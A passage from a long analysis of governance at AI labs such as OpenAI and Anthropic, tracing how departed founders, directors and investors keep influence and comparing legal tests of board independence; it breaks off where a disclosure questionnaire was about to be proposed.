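LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman announced in March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board. He had been one of the lab's early backers, and in 2019 his charitable foundation was among the first investors in its for-profit arm. He said that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he was a partner, was investing in companies that might build on OpenAI's technology, and that he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict between them and the lab.

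Hoffman also had a more direct conflict because he had co-founded Inflection AI in 2022. Inflection was training its own large language models and released a chatbot two months after he resigned. He had also been a Microsoft director since 2017, so he was on both companies' boards when Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. That overlap raises a separate legal question about shared directors.

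Hoffman's resignation ended his part in OpenAI's decisions, but he kept the rest of these positions. As a Microsoft director, he could still legitimately receive reports about OpenAI, Microsoft's most important AI partner. Those reports would come from Microsoft's management, so they would not require a leak from OpenAI, and OpenAI's confidentiality rules would not cover them. A lab in this position needs to check what its contracts allow the partner to tell the partner's board.

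Hoffman's ties became more complicated in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Inflection's other two co-founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. By then he was connected to both Inflection and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. His case illustrates the limits of resignation as a remedy. Leaving one board works well when the conflict comes from that seat alone, but Hoffman had at least three other positions that mattered. None of this is evidence that he passed on OpenAI's secrets.

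### Altman without a vote

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. For the next few days he had no formal position at the lab, but he arguably had more power over its future than he ever had as one of several directors. His leverage came from the staff, as more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

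Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. He ran the company without a vote on the board for more than three months. He regained his seat on 8 March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had finished reviewing his dismissal.

The choice of those three directors was the important decision. Text messages that emerged in Musk's lawsuit show Altman and senior Microsoft executives, including Nadella, discussing candidates in the days after the dismissal. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no right to appoint directors. Altman therefore had a say in who would oversee him, and the new board later oversaw the WilmerHale review of his conduct.

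Altman did not fully control the outcome, though. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him four days earlier, kept his seat, and the outgoing directors got Altman to agree to an investigation and to stay off the new board at first. This looks like a negotiated settlement in which each side could block names it disliked. It is much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the record of Musk's later contacts, because it includes the means of pressure, the discussion of candidates and the outcome within a single week. It still doesn't show that the pressure changed the outcome, since the outgoing directors might have accepted Taylor and Summers without any prompting from Altman or Microsoft.

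When a lab's board replaces its members in a crisis, the lab should record who suggested each candidate, who objected and what ties the candidates had to people with a stake in the result. OpenAI's public announcement contained only the names.

### Microsoft as an observer

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. When Altman formally returned on 29 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that a Microsoft vice president, Dee Templeton, had begun attending meetings.

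An observer's seat is mainly a channel for information. For Microsoft, the main benefit was probably that it would not be taken by surprise again. The risk for OpenAI was that Microsoft also sold competing products. Unless a contract or the board's rules restrict what observers may report, a company can reasonably expect an employee who observes a board meeting to tell it what happened.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying in a letter that the new board had made good progress and an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union had been examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, and many commentators took this to be the real reason, though both explanations could be true.

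Microsoft stayed in contact with OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI said it would have no more observers and would instead hold regular meetings with partners such as Microsoft and Apple and with its investors. This reduced Microsoft's access, because an observer can watch directors disagree, while a partner at such a meeting hears what management has decided to present. But Microsoft still had its investment, its contracts and its daily working relationship with OpenAI's engineers, so a critic who checked only who was in the boardroom would have overestimated the loss of access.

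### Who keeps what at Anthropic

Outsiders can use Anthropic's filing for its share sale to check for channels before a dispute begins. It is most informative about the founders. Each of the seven owns about 1.3% of the company, according to International Business Times Australia's *Who Is Daniela Amodei?*, so together they own roughly 9%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of them decides how to cast the special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote.

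A founder who resigned would apparently lose a say in that joint vote but would not have to give up ordinary shares. At the offering price of $83, each founder's holding was worth around $20 billion, which would give a departed founder a strong reason to keep contacting former colleagues.

Departures also concentrate power in the founders who stay. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the special share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days and a further 450-day transition has passed. If four founders left and three remained, any two of those three could direct just over half of the general shareholder vote, so a former founder close to both would need to persuade only those two. They would not control the company, because the trust would still choose most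 of the board, but their influence would matter in votes on the other directors and on shareholder proposals.

The filing is less helpful on investors. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), it identifies only two significant outside shareholders, Amazon and Alphabet, which were due to own about 14.7% and 13.7% after the offering, and it does not name holders below 5% individually. More than 300 investors have backed the company. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, led its $124 million first funding round in 2021. Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt are still investors, but the filing does not give the size of their stakes.

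Amazon and Alphabet hold much of their Anthropic stock in a class without ordinary votes, but they have other sources of leverage. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also bring in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, while those three sell competing models. A supplier that large would learn a good deal about a lab's plans just from its orders for computing power. It is less clear whether a supplier could change those plans, because Anthropic has several and can make them compete for its business.

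Sam Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic shows that a lab can take a large sum without giving the investor much influence. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022. Dario Amodei later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he had noticed warning signs, and so had kept Bankman-Fried off the board and given him non-voting shares. Singh reports that the shares were sold in FTX's bankruptcy. Anthropic had no director to remove and no voting bloc to worry about, although it had little control over who bought the shares.

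Among current directors, Yasmin Razavi has the clearest investor tie. She is a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital and pushed it to lead Anthropic's 2023 funding round when several rival firms were more interested in OpenAI. Spark's stake is now worth a reported $7 billion. If Razavi left the board, she and her firm would still have a strong financial interest in the company, so her departure would need similar checks to a founder's.

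Former directors are harder to track, because companies generally do not have to list a former director's shares unless they own more than 5% of the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was on Anthropic's board until 2024, so Open Philanthropy has had people on the boards of both labs. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested in Anthropic's first round. Finding these links requires piecing together old announcements from several organisations.

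Trustees leave with less influence, since they own no shares and the power to elect directors stays with the trust. Two of the original five left early. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI safety institute, and now helps to oversee Anthropic's main competitor from the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano's information about Anthropic is more than two years old, and in this industry most technical and financial information that old is out of date. Knowledge of how Anthropic's leaders think and negotiate probably stays useful for longer.

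The family tie noted on the 2017 grant page now also involves Anthropic. Karnofsky joined its technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. He had left OpenAI's board more than three years earlier, so the risk that he brought useful secrets with him was small. Anthropic did not announce the hire, but Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in *Fortune* the following month, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed it. The share filing later recorded the connection by including his options and stock units in his wife's holding.

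Daniela Amodei is also on the board's nominating and governance committee, which helps to find new directors. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is using an exemption for companies that a single holder controls, KSL reports. She is the chief executive's sister and the wife of an employee who once helped to govern OpenAI. All of this is public, and the trust still elects most of the directors. But anyone vetting a future board candidate should look for ties to her family as well as to Anthropic.

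### What predecessors do in ordinary companies

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often people who have given up power still affect decisions. Management researchers have studied larger samples, mostly of chief executives who step down but keep a seat on the board.

In *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair* (2012), Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick studied 181 changes of chief executive at high-technology companies, comparing successors whose predecessor stayed as chair with those whose predecessor did not. A company that is doing well may be happy to keep its old leader and also have less reason to change, so they controlled for the circumstances of each succession and tried to correct for the factors that lead a board to keep the predecessor.

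One study found that a new chief executive made fewer strategic changes when the old one stayed as chair, and that the company's performance remained closer to its previous level. A predecessor who stayed as chair did much more to prevent large improvements than to prevent large declines. This is evidence of changed decisions, which the Musk record mostly lacks. It also suggests that influence could leave few traces in anyone's messages, since a successor may drop a plan because they expect the chair to dislike it.

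Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Bernadette Minton and Carrie Pan reached a more favourable view in *Former CEO Directors* (2011). They studied former chief executives who returned to the board, whether or not as chair. Companies with such a director had better accounting results on average, and their boards responded more to poor performance when deciding whether to replace the successor. Some companies rehired the former chief executive after performing very badly. Companies were more likely to ask back successful and powerful leaders, so part of the difference in results may reflect the kind of company that keeps its old leader.

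The two papers can both be right, because a predecessor can make it harder for a successor to change course and still be a knowledgeable monitor. Whether that is good for the company depends on whether it needed to change. A lab that wants continuity in its safety policy might welcome the restraint that Quigley and Hambrick found.

Neither result transfers easily to someone who has left entirely. A chair sets the agenda, runs the meetings, receives the papers and votes on whether to keep the chief executive. Musk could do none of this after 2018, so the successor had less reason to anticipate his wishes. The people in these samples had also run their companies, whereas many departing donors and directors never managed the lab. If anything, a complete exit may free the people who remain. Altman testified that Musk's departure improved morale among employees who had disliked his "hardcore"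 approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), though Altman was defending himself against Musk at the time.

There is better evidence about whether people with no formal role get information. In *The Small World of Investing* (2008), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy matched American mutual fund managers with company directors who had attended the same universities. The managers invested more heavily in companies where they had such a connection, and a portfolio of connected shares beat unconnected ones by up to 7.8% a year, with the gains concentrated around company news. That timing suggests that useful information was reaching the managers, though some may have been better at judging people from a familiar background. Founding a lab together creates a much stronger bond than attending the same university,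 so it would be surprising if departed founders learned less.

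## Testing whether a director is independent of someone who has left

A lab that finds a tie between a sitting director and someone who has left must decide whether the director still counts as independent. The usual tests are a poor guide, because most of them cover ties to the organisation and its managers. They grew out of a worry that chief executives would fill their boards with friends, relatives and suppliers. The New York Stock Exchange explains in its listing rules that "the concern is independence from management", so it doesn't treat owning even a large block of shares as a bar to independence. A departed founder is no longer part of management, so a director can work for him, or have children with him, and still pass these tests.

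A director's independence should be judged in relation to a particular person and a particular decision. A director who is independent enough to set the chief executive's pay may be too close to the lab's former co-chair to decide whether the lab should sue that person.

### The count on the tax return

OpenAI's nonprofit had to apply one of these tests every year. Most sizeable American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, on which they state how many voting directors they have and how many of those are independent. Under the instructions of the IRS, the US tax agency, a director is independent only if all four of these conditions held throughout the tax year:

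- Neither the charity nor a related organisation paid the director as an officer or employee, and no outsider paid them for services to the charity in a way that the return must show.
- The charity and its related organisations did not pay the director more than $10,000 as a contractor, leaving aside reasonable fees for board service.
- Neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction that the charity must report on Schedule L, the part of the return that covers deals with insiders.
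- Neither of them took part in a similar transaction with a related organisation, such as a for-profit subsidiary.

The references to related organisations matter a great deal at OpenAI. In 2022 the nonprofit had gross receipts of only $44,485, because almost all its business ran through the for-profit arm.

A donor can give any amount and still be independent under this definition. Musk could have counted as an independent director of OpenAI while he was its largest donor, provided he took no pay and had no reportable deals with it.

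Schedule L covers founders who have left. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2023), a charity's creator or founder is an insider however long ago they left, and so is any company in which the founder holds more than 35%. The charity must generally report its business with such a person or company if payments exceed $100,000 in a year, or if a single deal exceeds the greater of $10,000 or 1% of the charity's revenue. But this rule covers the founder's deals with the lab, and a director can depend on the founder without being involved in any of them.

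In one IRS example, a director whose law firm bills the charity $120,000 is not independent if she owns more than 35% of the firm, but the bill does not affect her independence if she is an ordinary employee there. By the same reasoning, a director who works for a departed founder's company would remain independent even if that company sold the lab $1 million of services, as long as she was not one of the company's officers, directors or owners.

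The condition on outside pay comes closest to Zilis's situation. Under it, a director is not independent if a founder pays them to serve on the lab's board. But the form makes an exception when a company keeps paying an employee's normal salary while they volunteer at a charity and does not treat the salary as a gift to the charity. Few employers record what each part of a salary is for, so the condition would be hard to enforce against a founder who wanted to keep someone on a board.

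OpenAI reported nine voting directors in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 and counted six as independent. Three of the nine, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were executives paid by the for-profit arm. The other six were D'Angelo, Hoffman, Toner, Zilis, the technology executive Tasha McCauley and the former congressman Will Hurd. OpenAI therefore very probably counted Zilis as independent, five months after she had told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her children. That was probably correct under the wording of the form's instructions.

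The counts for other years make that inference somewhat less certain. In 2019 OpenAI counted six of its eight directors as independent, although it had named only five who were not employees. In 2020 it counted only four of eight. Part of the drop might be because Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, whose salary from the for-profit arm would have disqualified him. But she already worked there in 2019, so OpenAI seems to have applied the definition unevenly.

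OpenAI later reported a much higher share of independent directors: all three at the end of 2023, and eight out of nine for 2024. The three in 2023 were Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, a board that resulted from talks in which Altman and Microsoft's executives had discussed candidates. The form has no field for who helped to choose a director. It also sets no minimum number of independent directors, so a charity with none can file an accurate return.

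### California's limit on paid directors

California does set a minimum. Under *Corporations Code section 5227*, no more than 49% of a charity's directors may be "interested persons". The section covers nonprofit public benefit corporations, California's term for these charities, and not the for-profit public benefit corporations that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses.

An interested person is anyone the charity has paid for services in the previous 12 months, apart from reasonable directors' fees, or that person's sibling, ancestor, descendant, spouse or in-law. A nine-member board can have at most four interested directors. If a charity exceeds the limit, a court can remove directors or order the charity to enlarge the board or hold an election.

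This 49% limit almost certainly does not apply to OpenAI. The California Corporations Code places the section among its rules for the state's own nonprofits, while OpenAI's tax return lists Delaware as its legal home. California's attorney general can supervise charitable assets held in the state wherever the charity was formed, but that separate power doesn't make the limit apply.

OpenAI might have had trouble complying in 2020. If the four directors it did not count as independent were all interested persons, they made up 50% of the board. OpenAI could have argued that its for-profit arm paid its executives, whereas the section refers to pay from the charity itself. Zilis would not have been an interested person either way, because the charity paid neither her nor Musk.

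### The stock exchanges' rules

Nasdaq and the NYSE require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Each exchange lists ties that automatically prevent a director from counting as independent. These rules are often called bright-line tests.

| Tie | Nasdaq | NYSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Director worked for the company | Within the past three years | Within the past three years |
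| Close relative was an executive officer of the company | Within the past three years | Within the past three years |
| Company paid the director or a relative, other than board fees | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years |
| Company does business with another firm | Director or relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer there, and payments exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater | Director works there in any position, or a relative is an executive officer, and payments exceed $1 million or 2% of the other firm's revenue, whichever is greater |

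Nasdaq looks at business dealings in the current and past three fiscal years, and the NYSE at those in the past three. Both also disqualify directors from counting as independent if they have certain links to the company's auditor, or if their employer has one of the company's executives on its pay committee. There are exceptions for some relatives' salaries and for retirement pay.

The difference in the last row matters for a departed founder's staff. Suppose a founder's rocket company buys $5 million of computing services from a lab, which is more than 2% of the rocket company's revenue, and one of the company's engineers is on the lab's board. The NYSE would disqualify the engineer from counting as independent. Nasdaq's bright-line tests would do so only if the engineer were also an executive officer, a partner or a controlling shareholder of the rocket company. If the founder only gives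 the lab money, neither exchange's business test applies, because a gift is not a payment for property or services.

A director who passes every bright-line test still counts as independent only if the board agrees. NYSE boards must find that the director has no material relationship with the listed company. Nasdaq boards must consider any relationship that would interfere with the director's independent judgment, which is broader and could include a relationship with a former chair. A conscientious Nasdaq board could therefore use the existing rule to classify a departed founder's employee as non-independent, but nothing requires it to, and the directors making the decision may also be the founder's friends.

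OpenAI has never had listed shares, so these rules did not apply during Zilis's time on the board and are only a comparison. They could soon apply. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that OpenAI was considering a listing as early as 2027. If it lists, OpenAI could probably avoid the requirement for a majority of independent directors, because the NYSE waives it when one holder has more than half of the votes for directors, and the Foundation appoints every director of the Group. The waiver does not cover the audit committee, whose members must be independent.

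### Delaware asks who the director is beholden to

Delaware's courts look at the relationship between a director and the particular person with an interest in a decision. A director is not independent if they are beholden to that person, or so far under that person's influence that they could not decide on the merits. The test applies whether or not the person has a job at the company, which makes it the only major test here that fully covers someone who has left.

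Most of the case law comes from lawsuits that shareholders try to bring on a company's behalf. The board normally decides whether the company should sue, so the shareholders must first give reasons to doubt that enough directors could decide impartially.

An ordinary friendship is not enough to show that a director lacks independence. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a shareholder in Martha Stewart's media company argued that several directors could not judge her fairly because they moved in the same circles, had attended the same wedding and were described as her friends. Stewart also controlled about 94% of the votes. Delaware's Supreme Court still treated the directors as independent because the shareholder had not alleged facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their own reputation than the relationship with Stewart.

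The same court found such a fact in *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016). A director of the games company Zynga and her husband owned a private plane with its founder, Mark Pincus, who controlled about 61% of the votes. The judges reasoned that people seldom own a plane together unless they are very close. They also doubted the independence of two venture capitalists whom Zynga's own board had not classified as independent under Nasdaq's rules. In Delaware, failing an exchange's test is therefore evidence against a director's independence, though passing it is not conclusive.

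*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned whether gratitude could compromise a director's independence. W. J. Rankin had spent 28 years at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, where the Kruse family promoted him from assistant to chief financial officer. The family later led a campaign that raised over $450,000 for a college, which named a building after Rankin. After a listeria outbreak killed three people, shareholders wanted to sue the company's leaders, including its chief executive, Paul Kruse. The court doubted that Rankin could decide impartially on such a lawsuit. He had once voted against Kruse's wishes on whether the same person should be chair and chief executive, but suing someone is a much more personal decision.

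By that reasoning, a director's voting record is only limited evidence of independence. Zilis voted for Microsoft's investment in 2023, which Musk disliked, and that is evidence that he did not dictate her votes on OpenAI's business. It is much weaker evidence that she could have decided impartially to bring a claim against him for hiring away the lab's staff.

Donors can create the same sense of obligation. In a 2002 case about the retailer The Limited, a lower Delaware court doubted that Gordon Gee, a former president of Ohio State University, was independent of the company's founder, because the founder had given the university $25 million at Gee's request while Gee ran it. The court had this doubt even though the gift had already been made and Gee had since left the university. By the same logic, an academic on a lab's board may not be independent of a departed founder who made a large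 gift to the academic's research centre, even if the academic expects no more money.

The result often depends on who has the burden of proof. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, two Stanford professors on a special board committee had to show that they were independent of the directors and executives they were investigating. They failed because one of the directors under investigation also taught at Stanford and others were important donors to it. None of these ties was obviously stronger than the friendships in *Beam*, but there the shareholder had the burden of proof. A board checking its own members would do well to follow the Oracle case and ask whether the director could show independence from the founder, since few outsiders will have the facts to show the opposite.

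Delaware's law on directors' duties applied to OpenAI throughout Zilis's time there. The state's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that charities organised as corporations follow corporate rules on these duties, rather than the stricter rules for trustees. But OpenAI had no shareholders to bring a case like *Beam*, so the attorney general was the person most likely to ask a court whether Zilis was independent of Musk.

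### The 2025 changes to section 144

In March 2025 Delaware rewrote section 144 of its corporation law, which covers transactions in which directors, officers or controlling stockholders have a personal interest. If a listed company's board determines that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, a court must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which they are not a party. Challengers can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts".

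Those facts must show that the director has a material interest in the transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does. The relationship can be familial, financial, professional, employment-based or of any other kind that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Being nominated by an interested person does not by itself count against a director.

The stock exchanges test a director's independence from the company, and that focus now also affects Delaware law. If a Nasdaq board finds that a director has no ties to the company, it can gain a presumption that the director is independent in a deal between the company and a departed founder. A strong enough tie to the founder should still defeat the presumption, but the challenger has to know about the tie and describe it in detail.

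The amendments require a closer check when a controlling stockholder is involved. The board must then find the director independent of that stockholder as well, using the exchange's criteria as though the stockholder were the company. Someone qualifies as a controlling stockholder in one of three ways:

- They hold a majority of the votes.
- They have the right to choose directors who make up a majority of the board or hold a majority of its votes.
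- They hold at least a third of the votes, and with their managerial authority this gives them power equivalent to a majority holder's.

A donor with no shares meets none of these definitions, however influential they are, so a board need not ask whether its directors are independent of that donor. Musk received no stock for his donations, so he would not have been a controlling stockholder even when he was most involved. If he had controlled the votes of a listed lab, its board would have had to ask whether Zilis was independent of him, and her job at his companies would very likely have disqualified her.

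The one-third requirement also means that fewer large shareholders count as controlling a company. In January 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk, with 21.9% of Tesla's votes, had controlled the company for the purposes of his pay package, partly because of his close ties to its directors. That share of the votes would be too small under the new definition. The state's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it had been the wrong remedy.

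Shareholders soon challenged the amendments as unconstitutional. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld them in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, including their application to many earlier transactions. The court decided that the legislature could pass the law, but not how strong a friendship or a past job must be to overcome the presumption. Settling that will probably take several more cases.

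### One director under every test

Suppose a founder has left a lab's board and has no shares or job there. One of the lab's directors works for his other company and has children with him, but they are not married and do not live together. The lab pays her only ordinary board fees and does no business with the founder or his company. This is close to Zilis's position at OpenAI between 2020 and 2023, simplified to make the rules easier to apply.

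| Test | Result | Reason | Status at OpenAI, 2020–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRS Form 990 | Passes | Her pay comes from outside and is not for serving the lab; there is no reportable deal | Applied, for reporting only |
| California's 49% limit | Passes | The lab pays neither her nor a listed relative | Comparison only; OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit |
| Nasdaq bright lines | Passes | No job, pay or business tie to the lab | Comparison only; OpenAI was not listed |
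| NYSE bright lines | Passes | Same | Comparison only; OpenAI was not listed |
| Delaware case law, on a decision that does not affect the founder | Probably passes | He has no interest in the decision | Applied |
| Delaware case law, on a decision about the founder | Probably fails | He is her employer and the father of her children | Applied, mainly through the attorney general |
| Section 144 presumption, on a deal with the founder | Starts with the presumption, but probably loses it | Family and employment ties are strong facts against her | Comparison only; it dates from 2025 and needs a listing |

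The director passes all four tests that a company secretary could complete from a form. The only test she fails is whether she is independent for a particular decision, and in Delaware that question usually comes up in a lawsuit after the decision has been made.

OpenAI also had its own standard. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in that arm, and that those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. By 2023 it described its independent directors as people who held no equity in OpenAI. This sensibly guarded against directors who might profit from the lab, but a director with no equity and a job at a competitor's company would still have counted as independent.

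If the director married the founder, little would change in the table. He would count as family under the IRS, California and exchange rules, but she would still pass because he has no job, pay or business at the lab. She would start to fail if the lab hired him as a consultant for $150,000 a year, so the tests give more weight to a modest contract with the lab than to a shared household with someone who wants to influence it.

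A lab could close much of this gap without a change in the law by borrowing the method in section 144. It would list the people whose influence it is worried about, such as departed founders, large past donors and the owners of rivals, and apply the NYSE's tests with each of them and their companies in place of the lab. The director in the example would fail because she works for the founder's company. The board should also add unmarried partners and co-parents to the list of relatives, since the exchange covers them only if they share a home.

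### What research has found about friendly directors

There is decent evidence that formally independent directors can still be lenient with someone they have things in common with. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied the boards of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, from 1996 to 2005. They looked for things directors shared with the chief executive, such as a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry.

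Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards they studied were independent by the conventional definition, but only 62% were when social ties were also taken into account. The boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace a chief executive whose company was doing badly.

These measures are indirect. Two people from the same region who both studied engineering may never have met, and a shared industry may make a director more useful as well as more sympathetic. *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex* (2013), by Joseph Engelberg, Pengjie Gao and Christopher Parsons, offers another explanation for some of the pay gap. It found that well-connected chief executives earned more, apparently because their contacts were valuable to their companies. These executives would also tend to share more ties with their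 own directors.

Later work suggests that the effect of social ties depends on what the board is doing and on the kind of tie. In *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015), Breno Schmidt found that social ties were associated with better results for acquiring companies when the chief executive was likely to need advice, and with worse results when the executive needed close supervision. In *The Audit Committee: Management Watchdog or Personal Friend of the CEO?* (2014), Liesbeth Bruynseels and Eddy Cardinaels found weaker oversight where audit committee members knew the chief executive through friendship networks, such as clubs and charities, but not where they had met through work or education.

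That last result is encouraging for AI labs, where many ties come from working or studying together, but it is less reassuring about people who have been housemates or raised children together. These papers also concern ties to a sitting chief executive, who influences directors' pay, information and reappointment. A departed founder usually controls none of those things, so an equally strong social tie probably has less effect on a director's votes. Such a tie may have just as much effect on what the director tells the founder, but none of the papers measured that.

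### Whether stricter tests would empty the boards

The obvious objection to a stricter test is that too few people in such a small field would pass it. OpenAI's appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026 is a good case for judging how serious this problem is, but press reports disagree about which jobs he held.

News reports differ on whether OpenAI's new director had left the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his work there in the past tense and reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Financial News, called him a former head of the agency. *OpenAI新任董事会高官* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, described him as its current head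 and noted concern about a conflict of interest.

The best evidence that Paul Christiano was still at CAISI is the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, which described him as a current Senior Tech Advisor there. Its footnote about recusal would make little sense if he had left. He is a voting director of the Foundation and only an observer on the company's board. The idea that he ran the agency may come from April 2024, when the Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, a post below director. Before entering government, he had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

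Christiano passes the standard tests fairly easily. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so his old job falls outside the exchanges' three-year lookback, and the IRS considers only the current tax year. A lab that brings back a former employee should also ask whether that person kept any shares. Owning shares does not by itself disqualify a director under the exchange and tax tests, but it did under OpenAI's own standard.

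Christiano also seems independent in the everyday sense of being willing to disagree. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. A director who mainly wanted to please management would be unlikely to publish this on the day of the appointment, though it is easier to be frank on arrival than after several years among colleagues.

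His ties to people who have left OpenAI are more interesting, and the standard tests don't cover them. In 2017 he shared a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, and he was an Anthropic trustee until April 2024, less than two and a half years before OpenAI appointed him.

Even the stricter test would probably not exclude him. If OpenAI applied the NYSE's criteria to his ties with Anthropic instead of his ties with OpenAI, his trusteeship would fall within the three-year lookback, but trustees are not employees. The trusteeship would count against him only if Anthropic had paid him more than $120,000 in a year, which seems unlikely for part-time work. The house-sharing was too long ago to count. The stricter test would distinguish him from someone who currently works for a departed founder, which is roughly what it should do.

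Failing an independence test does not usually keep someone off a board. The stock exchanges require only a majority of independent directors, and California law would allow five members of an eleven-person board to be interested persons. OpenAI has described every Foundation director except Altman as independent, so it could reclassify several as not independent and still have an independent majority. Reclassifying them would mainly hurt committees that must be entirely independent, and safety committees, where expertise is hardest to replace.

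Labs can also recruit from other industries, as OpenAI did with the bank executives Vélez and Vince, but outsiders have ties too. Vince's bank, BNY, announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI in 2025. Under the NYSE's 2% test, a bank with over $18 billion in annual revenue could pay OpenAI more than $360 million a year before its chief executive automatically stopped counting as independent. Neither banker could easily replace Christiano in judging whether a model is safe to release.

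A reasonable policy for a small field would be to keep people like Christiano and test their independence again when a decision involves someone they are close to. He could vote on OpenAI's safety rules without difficulty. If the committee were deciding whether to share security findings with Anthropic, or to publicly accuse it of carelessness, the other directors would need to know about his trusteeship and his friendships there before deciding whether he should take part.

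## Getting hidden ties disclosed

A board can judge whether a director is independent of a departed founder only if it knows about the tie between them. Shivon Zilis was on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, according to *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026), and for much of that time most of her colleagues didn't know about her strongest tie to Musk. Gold reported from the trial that Musk offered in late 2020 to father children for her, and their twins, conceived by IVF, were born in November 2021. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, and even her father didn't know who the twins' father was.

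In July 2022 Zilis learned that the press was about to publish the story, and she told Altman. Brockman said he found out from the news, so her conversation with him that month presumably came after the article.

Her colleagues already knew that she worked for Musk's companies, which was reason enough to doubt her independence from him. They did not know that she also had children with him, a much stronger tie that would last even if she left those jobs.

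### The yearly questionnaire

Boards usually collect this kind of information by having each director fill in a questionnaire once a year. The IRS publishes a model conflict-of-interest policy for new charities, but it is a weak starting point for an AI lab. A director must disclose only a "financial interest", which means having one of these, directly or through business, investment or family:

- An ownership stake in an entity that has a transaction or arrangement with the charity.
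- Pay from the charity, or from a person or entity that has a transaction or arrangement with it.
- A potential stake in, or pay from, a person or entity with which the charity is negotiating.

All three depend on a deal, so a director who has children with the charity's former co-chair has nothing to disclose if the co-chair does no business with the charity. The model also includes an annual statement, but it mainly has directors confirm that they have read the policy and agree to follow it, and doesn't require them to list their ties.

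For years, OpenAI said in its tax returns that the public could see its conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them in late 2023, OpenAI declined and said it had stopped distributing such documents in 2022, Paresh Dave reported in *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). Without seeing the policy's wording, outsiders can't tell whether Zilis broke it. If the policy followed the IRS model, she probably didn't, unless OpenAI was doing or negotiating business with Musk or his companies.

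Delaware law may have required more of her. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), a chief executive had negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal for much higher pay at the combined company. The state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue him because they had plausibly alleged that the other directors would have found the proposal important to their decision. By that standard, Zilis should have disclosed her ties to Musk before the board made any decision about him, such as how to respond to his recruiting. Her duty is less clear for decisions that didn't involve him, and a director can read confidential papers for months before a decision about him comes up.

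A question that would have caught the tie has to name the people the lab is worried about and cover more than money. It could read:

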